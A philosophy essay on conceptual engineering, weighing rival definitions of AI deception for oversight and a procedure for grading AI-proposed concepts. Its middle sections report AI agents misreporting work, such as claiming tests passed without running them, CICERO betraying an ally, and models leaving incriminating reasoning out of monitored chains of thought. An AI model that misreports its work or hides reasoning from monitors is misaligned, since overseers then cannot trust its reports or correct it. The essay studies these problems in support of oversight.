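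If originalism is true, however, the proposal about H2O might count as a drastic revision of the concept of free will, since the concept would have the same origin as before, but it would be just as useless. Chemists also did well to replace phlogiston with a different concept, so whether a revision keeps the old concept doesn't determine whether it succeeds. An engineer can therefore find out whether her revision goes too far by checking whether people can still do what they needed the old concept for, without knowing which theory of concepts is right.

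### Letting the subject change

Under Nado's "radical functionalism", engineers may change the subject and replace a concept with one that has a completely different meaning. The only limit is that the concepts in the new scheme must together perform every function people still need. The direct replacement doesn't have to perform them all, and engineers can split functions between concepts, combine them or give some up.

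Prinzing thinks the continuity objection doesn't apply to the change from phlogiston to oxygen. Nado answers that continuity mattered there too, as the carburetor example shows, so it is simpler to apply one standard to both revisions and replacements. Her standard also covers changes to a whole system of concepts. Many biologists now classify animals by common ancestry, in groups called clades. The smallest clade that includes all fish also includes humans, so no concept in the new system corresponds to "fish". We can still ask whether the new system as a whole does what the old one did, though it would be pointless to ask whether biologists kept the concept or the topic.

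Nado's standard also allows engineers to give up a function for good reason. A league was originally the distance a person could walk in an hour, so travellers could use it to estimate how long a journey would take. We can't do this as easily with kilometres, but few people now walk far enough for that to matter.

One difficulty with this view is that an engineer who has neglected a function can usually add another concept to perform it. Someone could redefine "free will" as being a molecule of H2O and introduce "shmee will" for what we used to call free will. No function would be lost, but nothing would be gained either, and people would have to learn a new word. So preserving functions is not enough for success. The new concept must also meet Jorem's first condition, which is that it be good by the standards that apply to it.

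The other difficulty is that a concept in the new scheme may not be available to the people who need it. If only biologists learned the concept that replaced "fish" in the kitchen, it would not help cooks. An engineer who relies on some other concept to do a job should check that the people who need that concept will have it.

Nado leaves open what makes people need a function. Queloz, who specifies functions by their connection with our present concerns, could answer that people need a function if it serves a concern they still have. He also holds that attending to functions helps ease Strawson's worry about changing the subject. An engineer who follows him could treat continuity with the old concept as a sign that the new one still serves people's concerns, but the sign can mislead. If doctors had kept the old concept of death after ventilators were invented, they would have preserved continuity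 perfectly, but the concept would no longer have served them. Travellers who changed from leagues to kilometres, on the other hand, lost a function without losing anything they cared about.

### Keep, drop or move

Nado says that an engineer should ask whether the replacement serves all the purposes of the old concept, whether anything else makes up for what it doesn't do, and whether any remaining loss is justified. These questions suggest a check that an engineer can carry out in writing. She lists the jobs people use the old concept for and gives each job one of three marks:

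- *Keep*: people can go on using the same word for this job. She has to show that they can still do it about as well as before.
- *Move*: people will use another concept for it. She has to name the concept, and show that the people who need it will have it and know when to use it.
- *Drop*: people will no longer do this job. She has to explain why they don't need to, including to those who still want to. The use of the old legal concept of rape to shield husbands belongs here.

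To list the old concept's functions, the engineer has to study how people use it, perhaps with help from anthropologists and psychologists, as Nado suggests. A critic's counterexamples can also help. If he finds a case that the old concept covers and the new one doesn't, and can explain what people gained by including it, he has found a function to add to the list.

The engineer can avoid Belleri's problem by listing both descriptions of a function. For the concept of a family, she could mark "keeping track of how domestic life is organized" as *keep* and "marking off households based on heterosexual marriage" as *drop*. She has to defend each mark, but she doesn't have to decide which description gives the concept's real function.

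#### Splitting "true" in two

Kevin Scharp's proposal to replace truth with two concepts is a good case for the check. The everyday concept leads to a paradox if we apply it to the sentence "This sentence is not true". If the sentence is true, then things are as it says, so it is not true. But if it is not true, that is just what it says, so it is true. The reasoning relies on two rules:

1. If a claim is true, then things are as it says.
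2. If things are as a claim says, then it is true.

Scharp assigns each rule to a different concept. *Descending truth* obeys the first rule and *ascending truth* obeys the second, but neither obeys both without restriction. Consider the sentence "This sentence is not descending-true". If it were descending-true, it would not be descending-true, so it isn't. We have now derived the sentence itself, but we can't infer that it is descending-true, because descending truth doesn't obey the second rule without restriction.

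On one view, the main function of "true" is to let us accept or reject a claim without repeating it, or even without knowing what it is. Scharp's pair of new concepts does this well, so it would pass a test of this function alone. If everything a witness said is descending-true, then by the first rule things are as she said. If something she said is not ascending-true, then things are not as she said, since otherwise it would be ascending-true by the second rule.

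Suppose two friends, Ann and Ben, make a bet. Ann writes down a prediction that it will rain tomorrow and seals it in an envelope. They agree that Ben will pay her ten pounds if the prediction is true, and that she will pay him if it is not true.

If they had written "ascending-true" in both parts of the bet, Ann would win if it rained. But if it stayed dry, they could not use the second rule to show that her prediction was not ascending-true, so they could not show that Ben had won. With "descending-true", they could show that Ben had won if it stayed dry, but not that Ann had won if it rained. They could use both concepts, so that Ben pays if the prediction is ascending-true and Ann pays if it is not descending-true. But if Ann had written "This sentence is not descending-true", each would owe the other ten pounds.

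Scharp can reply that the two concepts agree about ordinary claims, such as a forecast of rain, so the friends could settle the bet with either one once they knew the claim was ordinary. But they have to word the bet while the envelope is still sealed, and part of the value of "true" is that we can use it for claims we haven't seen. With the everyday word, they could state a single condition and trust each other not to play tricks.

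| Job of "true" | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a claim without repeating it | Move to descending truth, in work on paradoxes | The first rule lets us infer that things are as the claim says |
| Rejecting a claim without repeating it | Move to ascending truth, in work on paradoxes | The second rule lets us infer that things are not as the claim says |
| Applying both rules to every sentence whatever | Drop, in work on paradoxes | This is what produces the contradiction |
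| Stating one condition that settles a matter either way, as in a bet | Keep the everyday word | Neither new concept does this by its own rule |
| Telling children and witnesses what we expect of them | Keep the everyday word | They would gain nothing from the distinction |

The last two jobs are a reason to split the concept only where avoiding paradox is the main concern, as Scharp originally did. Logicians can learn when to use each new concept, and everyone else can put up with a word that fails on a few odd sentences. The check counts against replacing "true" everywhere, even though the new concepts would do its main job.

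Splitting a word can harm people much more than this. Suppose a legislature had kept "marriage" for heterosexual couples and created "life partnerships" with identical legal rights for same-sex couples. If the main function of the legal concept is to assign rights, the two new concepts would perform it perfectly. But people also use "married" to tell neighbours, colleagues and relatives how to regard a couple, without having to explain the law. Same-sex couples would have had to do this with an unfamiliar term that set them apart. An engineer who had listed this job would have had to mark it *keep*, but she could not have justified that mark for same-sex couples.

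## Worked case: a concept of deception for overseeing AI systems

Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, to fix a fault in some software. The agent reports that it has fixed the fault and that every test passes, but it never ran the tests. An engineer believes the report and releases the software. Some researchers would say the agent deceived her, because its report gave her a false belief. Others would first ask whether the agent was trying to give her that belief or had merely ended its report with a sentence typical of such reports.

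The people who oversee AI systems have not settled on one of these concepts of deception. They want one for practical purposes, so we can ask which would serve those purposes best.

### Four jobs for the concept

The engineer has to decide whether to rely on what the agent tells her. If its report is false on a point that affects her decision, she has a problem whatever the cause. The cause matters more when she considers future reports, because an agent that misleads her on purpose may do so when the stakes are highest.

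The agent's developer has to decide whether to train it further to change its behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a public safety report on the model, describes an example. OpenAI gave the model tasks that it could not complete, sometimes by disabling the tools it needed, and rewarded it for admitting that it had failed. This is a sensible remedy for a model that claims success despite evidence of failure, but it would do little for one that had trusted a wrong database entry.

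Companies and regulators may also want to report incidents. Their counts will mean little unless two companies would classify the same episode in the same way. When a misleading report has harmed someone, people will want to assign blame, so they will ask whether a user requested the misleading text, the developer's training encouraged it, or the overseer ignored a warning.

### Defining deception by effect or by intent

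In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues call an AI system deceptive if it regularly gives people false beliefs and doing so serves some end other than the truth. Their definition doesn't require the system to have the goal of producing false beliefs. Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs or goals, and Park and colleagues did not want efforts to reduce the risk of deception to wait for an answer.

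One of their examples is CICERO, which Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and trick England. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England trusted it, CICERO told Germany that it was ready to attack. But the definition also covers a chatbot that agrees with whatever its user thinks, and a language model (a system that learns to write from very large amounts of text) that repeats the common misconception that cracking your knuckles can give you arthritis.

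Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition by intent in the same year. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it, an agent S deceives an agent T about a claim if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T has a false belief about the claim; and
3. S does not believe the claim.

They define belief and intention entirely by behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim is false. Roughly, it intends an outcome if it would have been willing to act differently if the outcome had been certain to happen anyway.

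Their first example is a war game. A signaller is strong nine times out of ten and otherwise weak, and it can defend or retreat. Its opponent sees only what it does, and wants to attack only if it is weak. The signaller scores 2 for not being attacked, plus 1 for doing what suits it, which for a weak signaller is retreating. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the opponent attacks only if it retreats. A weak signaller scores 2 by defending, whereas retreating would provoke an attack and score only 1. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the weak signaller would retreat and score 3, so it defends in order to prevent the attack. The opponent acts as though the signaller were strong, which is false, and the signaller knows that it is weak. The weak signaller therefore meets all three conditions.

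So we can test for intent without reading minds, as long as we can work out what an agent would have done if one thing had been different. Sahbane and colleagues could do this for every possible situation in their games, but they say it might become intractable for larger, more realistic problems.

The model that repeats a myth about knuckles is deceptive by Park and colleagues' definition but probably not by Ward's, since it may have no goal that depends on what its user decides. Later publications vary the definition further. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) broadly accepts Park and colleagues' classification of the risks but concentrates on systems that deceive the people evaluating them, since this could make many other risks worse. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with the same short title, describes deceptive systems as inducing false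 beliefs for their own benefit. Requiring a benefit may help to explain how deception arises, but the engineer who released the software is equally badly off whether or not the agent gained from her mistake.

### The definitions in current use

Many recent definitions compare what a system tells people with a record of what happened. OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's actions or its internal reasoning. Researchers can read much of that reasoning in the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. On this definition, a response can be deceptive even if nobody believes it and the model did not intend anyone to believe it.

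OpenAI used the definition to check whether retraining had worked. In coding tasks with an obstacle that the model could not overcome, it classified 17 per cent of the new model's responses as deceptive, compared with 47 per cent for an earlier model, o3. When web-browsing tools were broken, the figures were 11 and 61 per cent, and when a question referred to a missing image, 9 and 87 per cent. These improvements are large, but they are weaker evidence of how the new model behaves elsewhere, because OpenAI had trained it on much the same kinds of tasks.

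OpenAI also used an automatic monitor to read the chains of thought from a sample of conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged 4.8 per cent of o3's responses and 2.1 per cent of the new model's. On an internal set of conversations, 81 per cent of the responses it flagged were deceptive (its precision), and it flagged 84 per cent of the deceptive responses (its recall). If deception is rarer in real conversations than in that set, the monitor's precision will be lower there, other things being equal.

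In its later system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI added two behaviours to those it tested as deceptive: asking for unnecessary confirmation, and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. Asking for confirmation does not obviously misrepresent anything. Its inclusion makes more sense if the list is meant to identify habits to train away than if it is meant to help users decide which reports to distrust.

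Researchers who design tests also differ on what counts as deception. *AgentDecept* (2026) counts an agent as deceptive only if the record of what it did shows that it materially misled its user about the task, its actions or their outcome. Failing at the task is not enough. Silence counts only if the agent knew an important fact and withholding it would leave the user with a false understanding. An agent that relies on a corrupted tool result is not deceptive if it had no reason to suspect the corruption.

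*ASSERT* (2026), which proposes a way to audit conversational systems, is less lenient. It defines deception as material misrepresentation relative to whatever facts and documents the auditors treat as the truth. A system counts as deceptive if it presents a claim as settled or verified when those materials don't support this, even if the claim is right. An agent that relied on a corrupted tool without knowing it was corrupted also seems to count as deceptive if the auditors know about the corruption.

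Researchers also disagree about whether ordinary factual errors count as deception. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) reports hallucinations and failures of ability separately from active deception, but *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists tests of factual accuracy among tests of "behavioral" deception. A model that confidently gave the wrong date for a battle would raise its deception score under the second scheme but not the first.

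Even one group's figures for deception can depend on how it defines the term. After OpenAI published its system card, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* adopted a stricter definition of deception for one of its tests, an impossible coding task. The stricter definition may be an improvement, but we can't tell until Apollo's readers know what they will use the count for.

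### Why it is hard to label cases of deception

To check whether a detector works, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that we do not yet have such examples. They want to detect strategic deception, in which an AI systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve a goal. They set aside flattery and similar habits because developers can measure these by watching what an AI does, and then train it to behave better. A strategically deceptive AI, however, might try to undermine those measurements. They therefore chose a definition that serves a specific function, finding the cases that ordinary testing could miss.

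#### Strategy, role-play and changes of belief

It is often unclear whether a system is following a strategy or only a reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may simply have learned that whining gets it outside. Whining that continues when the owner is clearly sceptical suggests a learned response. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything.

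Role-play creates another difficulty. MASK, a test of honesty, includes a scenario that casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents. The President asks whether there has been a breach, and the model's instructions imply that there has. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, replied that everything was secure. MASK's rules would label this reply dishonest, but it is written like a scene from a novel, with the agent snapping to attention and holding the President's gaze. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be likely to write such a prompt, it very often answered that it was a researcher or engineer working on AI. They admit that asking about a scenario may itself make a model more likely to identify it as artificial.

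Park and colleagues respond to worries about role-play by saying that an AI system can learn to adopt deceptive roles, and that this can cause harm whether or not the system believes what it says. This is right if we are deciding whether to rely on a report, since a false report is just as dangerous to the engineer when the agent is playing a role. It doesn't help Smith and colleagues, who need to know whether their detector has found an intention to mislead or an ability to role-play.

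A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini admit that it wasn't. After a MASK scenario, by contrast, Gemini almost always identified itself correctly when told to stop role-playing. They infer that the Qwen prompt may really have changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case Gemini was not lying when it claimed to be Qwen.

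This is also a problem for the definition by intent. To apply it, we have to work out what a system would have done if something had been different. The natural way to do this with a language model is to change the prompt and run the model again, but the new prompt may also change the model's beliefs or start it role-playing. We are also often unsure what a language model believes or wants, whereas we know roughly what animals want and can infer their beliefs from their actions.

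Smith and colleagues expect agents to be easier to study than chatbots, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. They also consider using the chain of thought to label cases. This works when a model writes that it intends to deceive, but it would label a case as honest whenever the model left that intention unwritten. They predicted that more capable models might put less of their deceptive reasoning into words. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides some recent support for this, reporting that the model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. This change makes the chain of thought weaker evidence, but it doesn't show that deception has increased, since OpenAI also found that Astra's behaviour was better aligned overall.

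#### Evidence and its cost

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming by AI systems, the covert pursuit of goals their makers don't want, with earlier attempts to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee named Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Enthusiasm faded after Herb Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee and found that its trainers had been unknowingly prompting its signs.

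Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, say that a deceiver must mislead someone with false information while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. They advise researchers to be cautious about using the word when they can't establish both. In one experiment, a model playing an assistant at a car company wrote favourable comments about the company when told to. It later didn't mention this to an auditor who asked about unethical requests. The experimenters called this spontaneous deception. Summerfield and colleagues argue that omitting something is different from stating a falsehood, and that the model may not have thought the request unethical.

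They also want researchers to include control conditions. Many experiments give a model two conflicting aims in a frightening setting. A model might waver in the same way if someone told it to recommend one dessert and also told it that another was better, which would make the result much less alarming. Even a well-controlled experiment may not show where the behaviour came from. As *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out, if the prompt, the training or the software around a model supplied a goal that explains what it did, its behaviour is not evidence of a further goal of its own. Someone assigning blame would therefore need to look at all three.

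Summerfield and colleagues argue that we should assess evidence of scheming without bias, because letting the stakes affect our assessment encourages groupthink. This is right about evidence, but it does not fully answer the objection that scheming could be catastrophic, so we should accept almost any evidence of it and take precautions early. An overseer can judge that a system is probably honest and still check its report, because checking takes little effort and a mistake would do serious harm. If she writes down how bad each kind of error would be, she can act cautiously without exaggerating what she knows.

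### Three definitions compared

This example and its figures are invented. Suppose an overseer has 1,000 episodes in which an AI system reported on its work. In 100 of them, the report misled her about something that affected a decision. In 40 of these 100, the system's own record of what it had done, observed and reasoned contradicted what she came to believe. In the other 60, the record was mistaken too, perhaps because the system had relied on bad data.

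She is considering three definitions:

- **A:** a system deceives someone if it causes her to have a false belief.
- **B:** a system deceives someone if it intends her to have a false belief.
- **C:** a system deceives someone if what it tells her contradicts its own record on a matter that bears on overseeing it.

A is simpler than Park and colleagues' definition, and broader because it covers isolated accidents. B is a rough version of the definition by intent. Another AI system has proposed C, which resembles OpenAI's definition and the one in *AgentDecept*. Suppose also that investigators eventually learn everything about every episode, so that the figures show how good the definitions are rather than how easy they are to apply.

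A covers 200 episodes, including all 100 that misled the overseer on a decision. The other 100 gave her false beliefs that didn't affect a decision, such as a wrong idea of when the system had saved a file. B covers 20 episodes, all among the 40. It misses the other 20 because, although the system's record held the truth, the system wasn't trying to make her believe anything false. C covers 50 episodes. Of these, 35 are among the 40, and in the other 15 the overseer saw that the report was wrong, so it misled no one. C misses 5 of the 40 because the system misled her without saying anything that its record contradicted.

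#### Counting the costs

Each job needs a target, meaning the set of episodes the definition should cover, and a penalty for each kind of error. For deciding when to rely on reports, the target is all 100 episodes in which a report misled the overseer. A miss has a penalty of 10, because she acts on false information. A false alarm has a penalty of only 1, because she checks a report she could have trusted. For retraining, the target is the 40 episodes in which the system's record held the truth. A miss again has a penalty of 10, because the fault remains. A false alarm has a penalty of 5, because retraining takes effort and can make a system worse. In GPT-5's conversations, for instance, OpenAI's monitor counted some failures to cite sources as deceptive, even though there was often nothing relevant to cite. Training a model to cite something anyway would hardly make it more honest.

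| | Reliance: misses | Reliance: false alarms | Reliance: cost | Retraining: misses | Retraining: false alarms | Retraining: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: causes a false belief | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 160 | 800 |
| B: intends a false belief | 80 | 0 | 800 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| C: contradicts the record | 65 | 15 | 665 | 5 | 15 | 125 |
| No definition | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 40 | 0 | 400 |

For example, C's total penalty for reliance is 665, from 65 misses at 10 each and 15 false alarms at 1 each. The last row shows the penalties for covering no episodes. By this measure, a developer who retrained the system on everything A covers would do worse than one who never used a concept of deception. But A is easily the best of the three definitions for deciding when to rely on a report.

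#### What the costs leave open

If the overseer wants a single definition for both jobs, she has to decide how much each job matters. Let *w* be the share of the weight that she gives to reliance, so that retraining gets 1 − *w*. The overall costs of A and C are then:

- A: 100*w* + 800(1 − *w*)
- C: 665*w* + 125(1 − *w*)

A has the lower weighted total only if *w* is greater than 675/1,240, or about 54 per cent. If she weighs the jobs equally, C is better, with a total of 395 against A's 450. If she gives reliance slightly more weight, A is better. Someone who has not decided how to weigh the jobs therefore can't say which is better.

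She can still reject B, because it does worse than C on both jobs and so does worse overall however she weights them. She doesn't need exact figures for how bad each error is. For each job, C finds 15 more of the target episodes than B does and raises 15 more false alarms, so C is better whenever a miss is worse than a false alarm. For retraining, B would be better if a false alarm counted for more than 10, which could happen if retraining often damaged a system that had nothing wrong with it.

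A partly specified function can thus eliminate a candidate without ranking the rest. People who disagree about the weights can still agree to rule out B for these two jobs. B could be the right definition for a different job, such as deciding whether a company should publicly accuse its system, or the person who prompted it, of trying to deceive customers, because a false accusation may be worse than a missed case. Someone would still have to overcome the labelling difficulties to apply it.

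### Who chose the target?

A retraining team could object to the target of 40. In the 15 episodes that misled no one, the system still contradicted its own record, and the overseer avoided being misled only because she was alert. A developer may well want to correct this before the system reports to someone less careful. If the team adds these 15 episodes to the target, the cost of retraining falls to 50 for C and rises to 950 for A and 350 for B. A then beats C only if reliance gets more than about 61 per cent of the weight.

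The objection seems right, but it brings the target very close to what C already covers. Someone who thinks that only intended deception calls for retraining could choose B's 20 episodes as the target, and B would then match it perfectly. Any definition will pass if its author can make the target match it. The overseer therefore has to justify the target by what the developer needs to correct, before she sees which definition it favours. This matters especially for C, because an AI system proposed it. Whether such a system may also write the specification is a separate question.

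The weights given to misses and false alarms need a justification too, because the two errors affect different people. If a false report reaches a hospital, its patients bear the consequences of the miss, while the developer pays for investigating false alarms. A developer who sets the weights alone has a reason to overstate the harm of false alarms, and a customer has a reason to understate it. Both should have a say, and where they can't agree, the overseer can repeat the calculation with each set of weights. If B loses both times, their disagreement doesn't affect that part of the verdict.

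The choice of candidates also affects the outcome. *AgentDecept* and *ASSERT* both require a misrepresentation to be material. If the overseer similarly narrowed A to false beliefs that affect a decision, A would cover exactly the 100 episodes. Its cost would be 0 for reliance and 300 for retraining with the original target, so it would beat C if reliance had more than about 21 per cent of the weight. But people can't always tell in advance which beliefs will affect a decision, so the narrower definition might be harder to apply while there is still time to check a report.

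### One word or two?

The overseer can use a different definition for each job. With A for reliance and C for retraining, the costs are 100 and 125, for a total of 225. The total is 790 with C alone, which is the best single definition when both jobs count equally. Jenkins likewise proposed two concepts of woman because no single one did everything that feminists needed. The case for separate concepts is simpler here because the engineer who reads reports and the developer who retrains the system are often different people, and each could learn the concept she needs.

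But calling both of them "deception" would be a mistake. From the same 1,000 episodes, a company could report a deception rate of 20 per cent using A, 5 per cent using C or 2 per cent using B. Readers who compared two companies' figures might think that one system was more honest when the companies had only defined the word differently.

The word also suggests intent. If a newspaper reports that an AI system deceived its overseer 200 times, many readers will conclude that it was trying to, although A doesn't require intent. It would be clearer to call A "misleading report" and C "misreporting", and to keep "deception" for B, which is closest to the word's ordinary meaning. Park and colleagues might worry that milder words would make a serious problem sound harmless, and a company could use them that way. But the company would also have to publish the 200 misleading reports, rather than leave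 them out on the grounds that it could not prove the system intended them.

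## Grading concepts that an AI system proposes

One of the three definitions of deception came from an AI system, and the overseer counted errors the same way for all three. That was fair, since a definition works equally well whoever wrote it. But she had already decided what she needed a definition for, and she had only one from an AI system to consider. An AI system can produce fifty definitions in a few minutes, each with a plausible account of its purpose.

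### What language models have done with definitions

Researchers have mostly tested whether language models can apply a definition or repair one. In *Conceptual engineering using large language models*, Allen (2023) had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, apply three definitions of "planet" and three of "woman". The definitions of "planet" included the one astronomers adopted in 2006, and those of "woman" included Haslanger's. For each concept, he took 50 things that Wikidata, a public database, lists under that concept and 50 that it doesn't. He gave GPT-4 a definition of the concept and a short Wikipedia summary of each thing, and it wrote an argument before answering "positive" or "negative".

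GPT-4 matched Wikidata in 96 to 98 cases out of 100, depending on the definition. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.92 to 0.96. Allen thought Wikidata, not GPT-4, was wrong in 12 of the 18 mismatches.

These scores don't show that GPT-4 followed the definitions. The astronomers' definition requires a planet to orbit the Sun, so at most eight of the 50 planets in the sample can meet it, yet GPT-4 accepted 49. A model that applied the definition strictly would have scored badly. The three definitions of "woman" also got nearly the same score, although Haslanger designed hers for a purpose that a dictionary definition doesn't serve. Allen's test measures how well a definition fits an existing classification, but engineers often revise a concept to change that classification.

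Allen (2024) presents the method as a version of a thought experiment by Carnap, in which an investigator gives a robot a definition and asks whether the definition covers some individual. Rudolph, Shech and Tamir (2024), in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, suggest that language models could also be used to expose bias in the typical examples people associate with a concept. That could help an engineer see what needs revising.

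In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had models revise simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as "A game is an activity done for fun". One copy of a model described a case that the definition got wrong, another copy repaired the definition, and the process repeated. A good early counterexample was a professional poker player who is too stressed to enjoy the game.

The models soon produced fewer good counterexamples. In the longest runs, three models took turns for 50 rounds, and Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, judged the results. By its ratings, the share of valid counterexamples fell from 48 to 9 per cent. The average definition grew from 11 words to 95, but accuracy stopped improving after the second round.

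Five people also judged 60 of the counterexamples, taken from runs in which Opus had played both parts. On average they accepted 32 per cent, while Opus accepted 60 per cent. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested five models on definitions from an international standard and on falsified versions of them. All five were much better at spotting the falsified definitions than at recognizing the correct ones. Both results suggest that language models find fault with definitions too readily.

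None of these studies grades a definition by whether it helps people do what they need the concept for. This may explain some of the disagreement among Drucker and Mahowald's judges, who had no stated purpose to go by. Four of the five people said that children's make-believe without rules is not a game, while Opus classified it as one. A psychologist who studies play may want a concept that covers make-believe, but someone who organizes tournaments doesn't need one.

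### A function chosen to fit

Suppose an energy regulator forbids suppliers from cutting off "vulnerable" customers who haven't paid their bills, and wants a better definition of the word. An AI system proposes that a customer is vulnerable if and only if the supplier's records list a medical device that runs on electricity. It adds that the concept's function is to let call-centre staff decide quickly and consistently whom to protect.

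The definition serves this function almost perfectly, because staff only need to look at a screen. But it leaves out a ninety-year-old man with a weak heart who heats his flat with electricity and has never told his supplier about his health. The regulator wanted to protect people like him. The system could have proposed this definition without intending to mislead anyone, because whoever writes a definition and its function together, human or AI, is likely to make them match.

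Asking an AI system for more proposals doesn't settle which one to use. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), which discusses the use of AI in social measurement, describes a hypothetical researcher who asks a model for many ways to score a concept such as economic policy uncertainty. Each is plausible, but each draws the concept's boundary in a slightly different place, so in picking one the researcher is choosing which concept to measure. She can't learn from the model which one answers her research question.

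Leaving the purpose unstated doesn't help either. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found that researchers who use models to label texts often fail to specify their concepts. In one case, researchers asked a model to return 1 if a text was offensive and 0 if it wasn't, but didn't define "offensive", which left the definition to the model.

### Why consistency does not supply the function

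*Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that an AI system could work out the regulator's purpose from everything else it has learned about what people value. In some fields, truths are so closely connected that we can infer a missing one from the rest. For example, if we know that New York is east of San Francisco, we can infer that San Francisco is west of New York. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has cited this "web of truth" as a reason to expect language models to overcome gaps and errors in their training data.

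Queloz argues that values may not form such a web. He draws on value pluralists such as Berlin and Williams, who hold that there are many distinct values, some of which conflict, and that no common unit or fixed ranking settles every conflict. If two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one is false, but when honesty conflicts with kindness, we may have real reason to honor both and may rightly regret whatever we sacrifice. A system that removed such conflicts would describe our values less accurately.

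The regulator faces a conflict of this kind. To find the man of ninety, staff would have to ask people who are behind with their bills about their health, which intrudes on their privacy. She can't deduce how much intrusion is acceptable from the fact that people value both health and privacy, so she has to judge which matters more here.

The argument depends on value pluralism. A utilitarian who thinks that only welfare is valuable in itself would say that the regulator's question has an answer that a system could in principle calculate. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that the trouble lies in present AI architectures, which are indifferent to systematic structure in every field. Both diagnoses could be right. A better architecture might help a model fill in a map, but if the pluralists are right about values, there is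 no consistent whole for it to recover.

A system could also learn people's priorities from what they say and do, without relying on consistency. Queloz allows that a model might become good at predicting what its user considers relevant, but he argues that the user still has to judge what is most important in her situation. He is writing about individuals deciding what to do, but his point seems to apply to a regulator too, since she has to answer for her decision.

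An AI system can still help the regulator see what is at stake. Queloz describes a model called Kaleido that takes a situation, such as lying to protect a friend's feelings, generates a hundred considerations and filters them for relevance. A similar model could remind her about privacy before she decides what the concept is for.

### Untested effects and disputed concerns

Nobody has used a newly proposed concept, so a grader has to predict what it would do. A regulator with fifty proposals can't try them all, so most of her verdicts will rest on prediction. Allen suggests combining his method with models that simulate groups of speakers. Simulated staff could show with little effort that a phrase is ambiguous, but they are poor evidence of how real staff with targets to meet would behave. For example, if suppliers have to protect only customers whose illnesses they have recorded, they have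 a reason to stop asking about illness.

The grader also has to know whose concerns the effects should serve. On Queloz's definition, a concept has a concern-based function only if its users have a concern that it helps to satisfy. Suppose suppliers let AI agents use the concept to decide whom to cut off. Philosophers disagree about whether such agents care about anything. If they care about nothing, the concept has no concern-based function on a strict reading of the definition, even though lives depend on it.

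The regulator can avoid this result by naming the people the agents work for and the people the agents' decisions affect. She doesn't have to settle whether AI systems have concerns. If someone later showed that they do, she would have to consider whether those concerns should count too. But a system's concerns would get no extra weight just because it had proposed the concept.

The regulator should also record people's concerns before she reads any proposals. Queloz holds that an engineered concept must serve the concerns we have before the engineer intervenes. If she first reads a persuasive case for speed and consistency, she may come to think she had wanted them all along.

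### A grading procedure

People should therefore write the functional specification first. For the regulator, these people would include call-centre staff, doctors and customers whom suppliers have cut off. An AI system may suggest considerations, but people decide which to include and how much each matters. The result might read:

- The users are call-centre staff at energy suppliers.
- They need to avoid cutting off anyone whose health would be in serious danger without heat or power.
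- They have the customer's account and one telephone call to go on.
- The effect should be that customers in danger keep their supply.
- The alternative is the present rule, which protects only customers over 75.
- A proposal passes if staff using it would protect at least nine in ten customers in danger and no more than one in ten of the others.

The proposing system should see this specification, since it can't design for a need that nobody has described. But it should not see the past cases the graders will use, because it could then write a definition that fits only those cases.

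Someone who won't be grading then mixes the proposals with the present rule and some definitions written by people, and removes the names. To make such comparisons fairer, *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) matched rival definitions in length, number of examples and readability, so that differences between people's ratings would reflect the concepts themselves. The regulator can't match definitions quite so closely, because one that needs 95 words to list its exceptions is harder for staff to use, and shortening it would hide that defect.

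At least two people grade every proposal without consulting each other, and give a reason for each verdict. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, followed a similar procedure for 951 critiques of philosophical and other arguments. Their written rubric covered, for example, how central the criticized point was and how successfully the critique attacked it. They hid the source of each critique, though they report that raters could often recognize a language model's work. When two raters gave very different scores, they discussed the case and could add a new rating, but the original ratings stayed on record. The regulator should keep the original grades too, because graders who talk can reach agreement through the discussion rather than through the specification.

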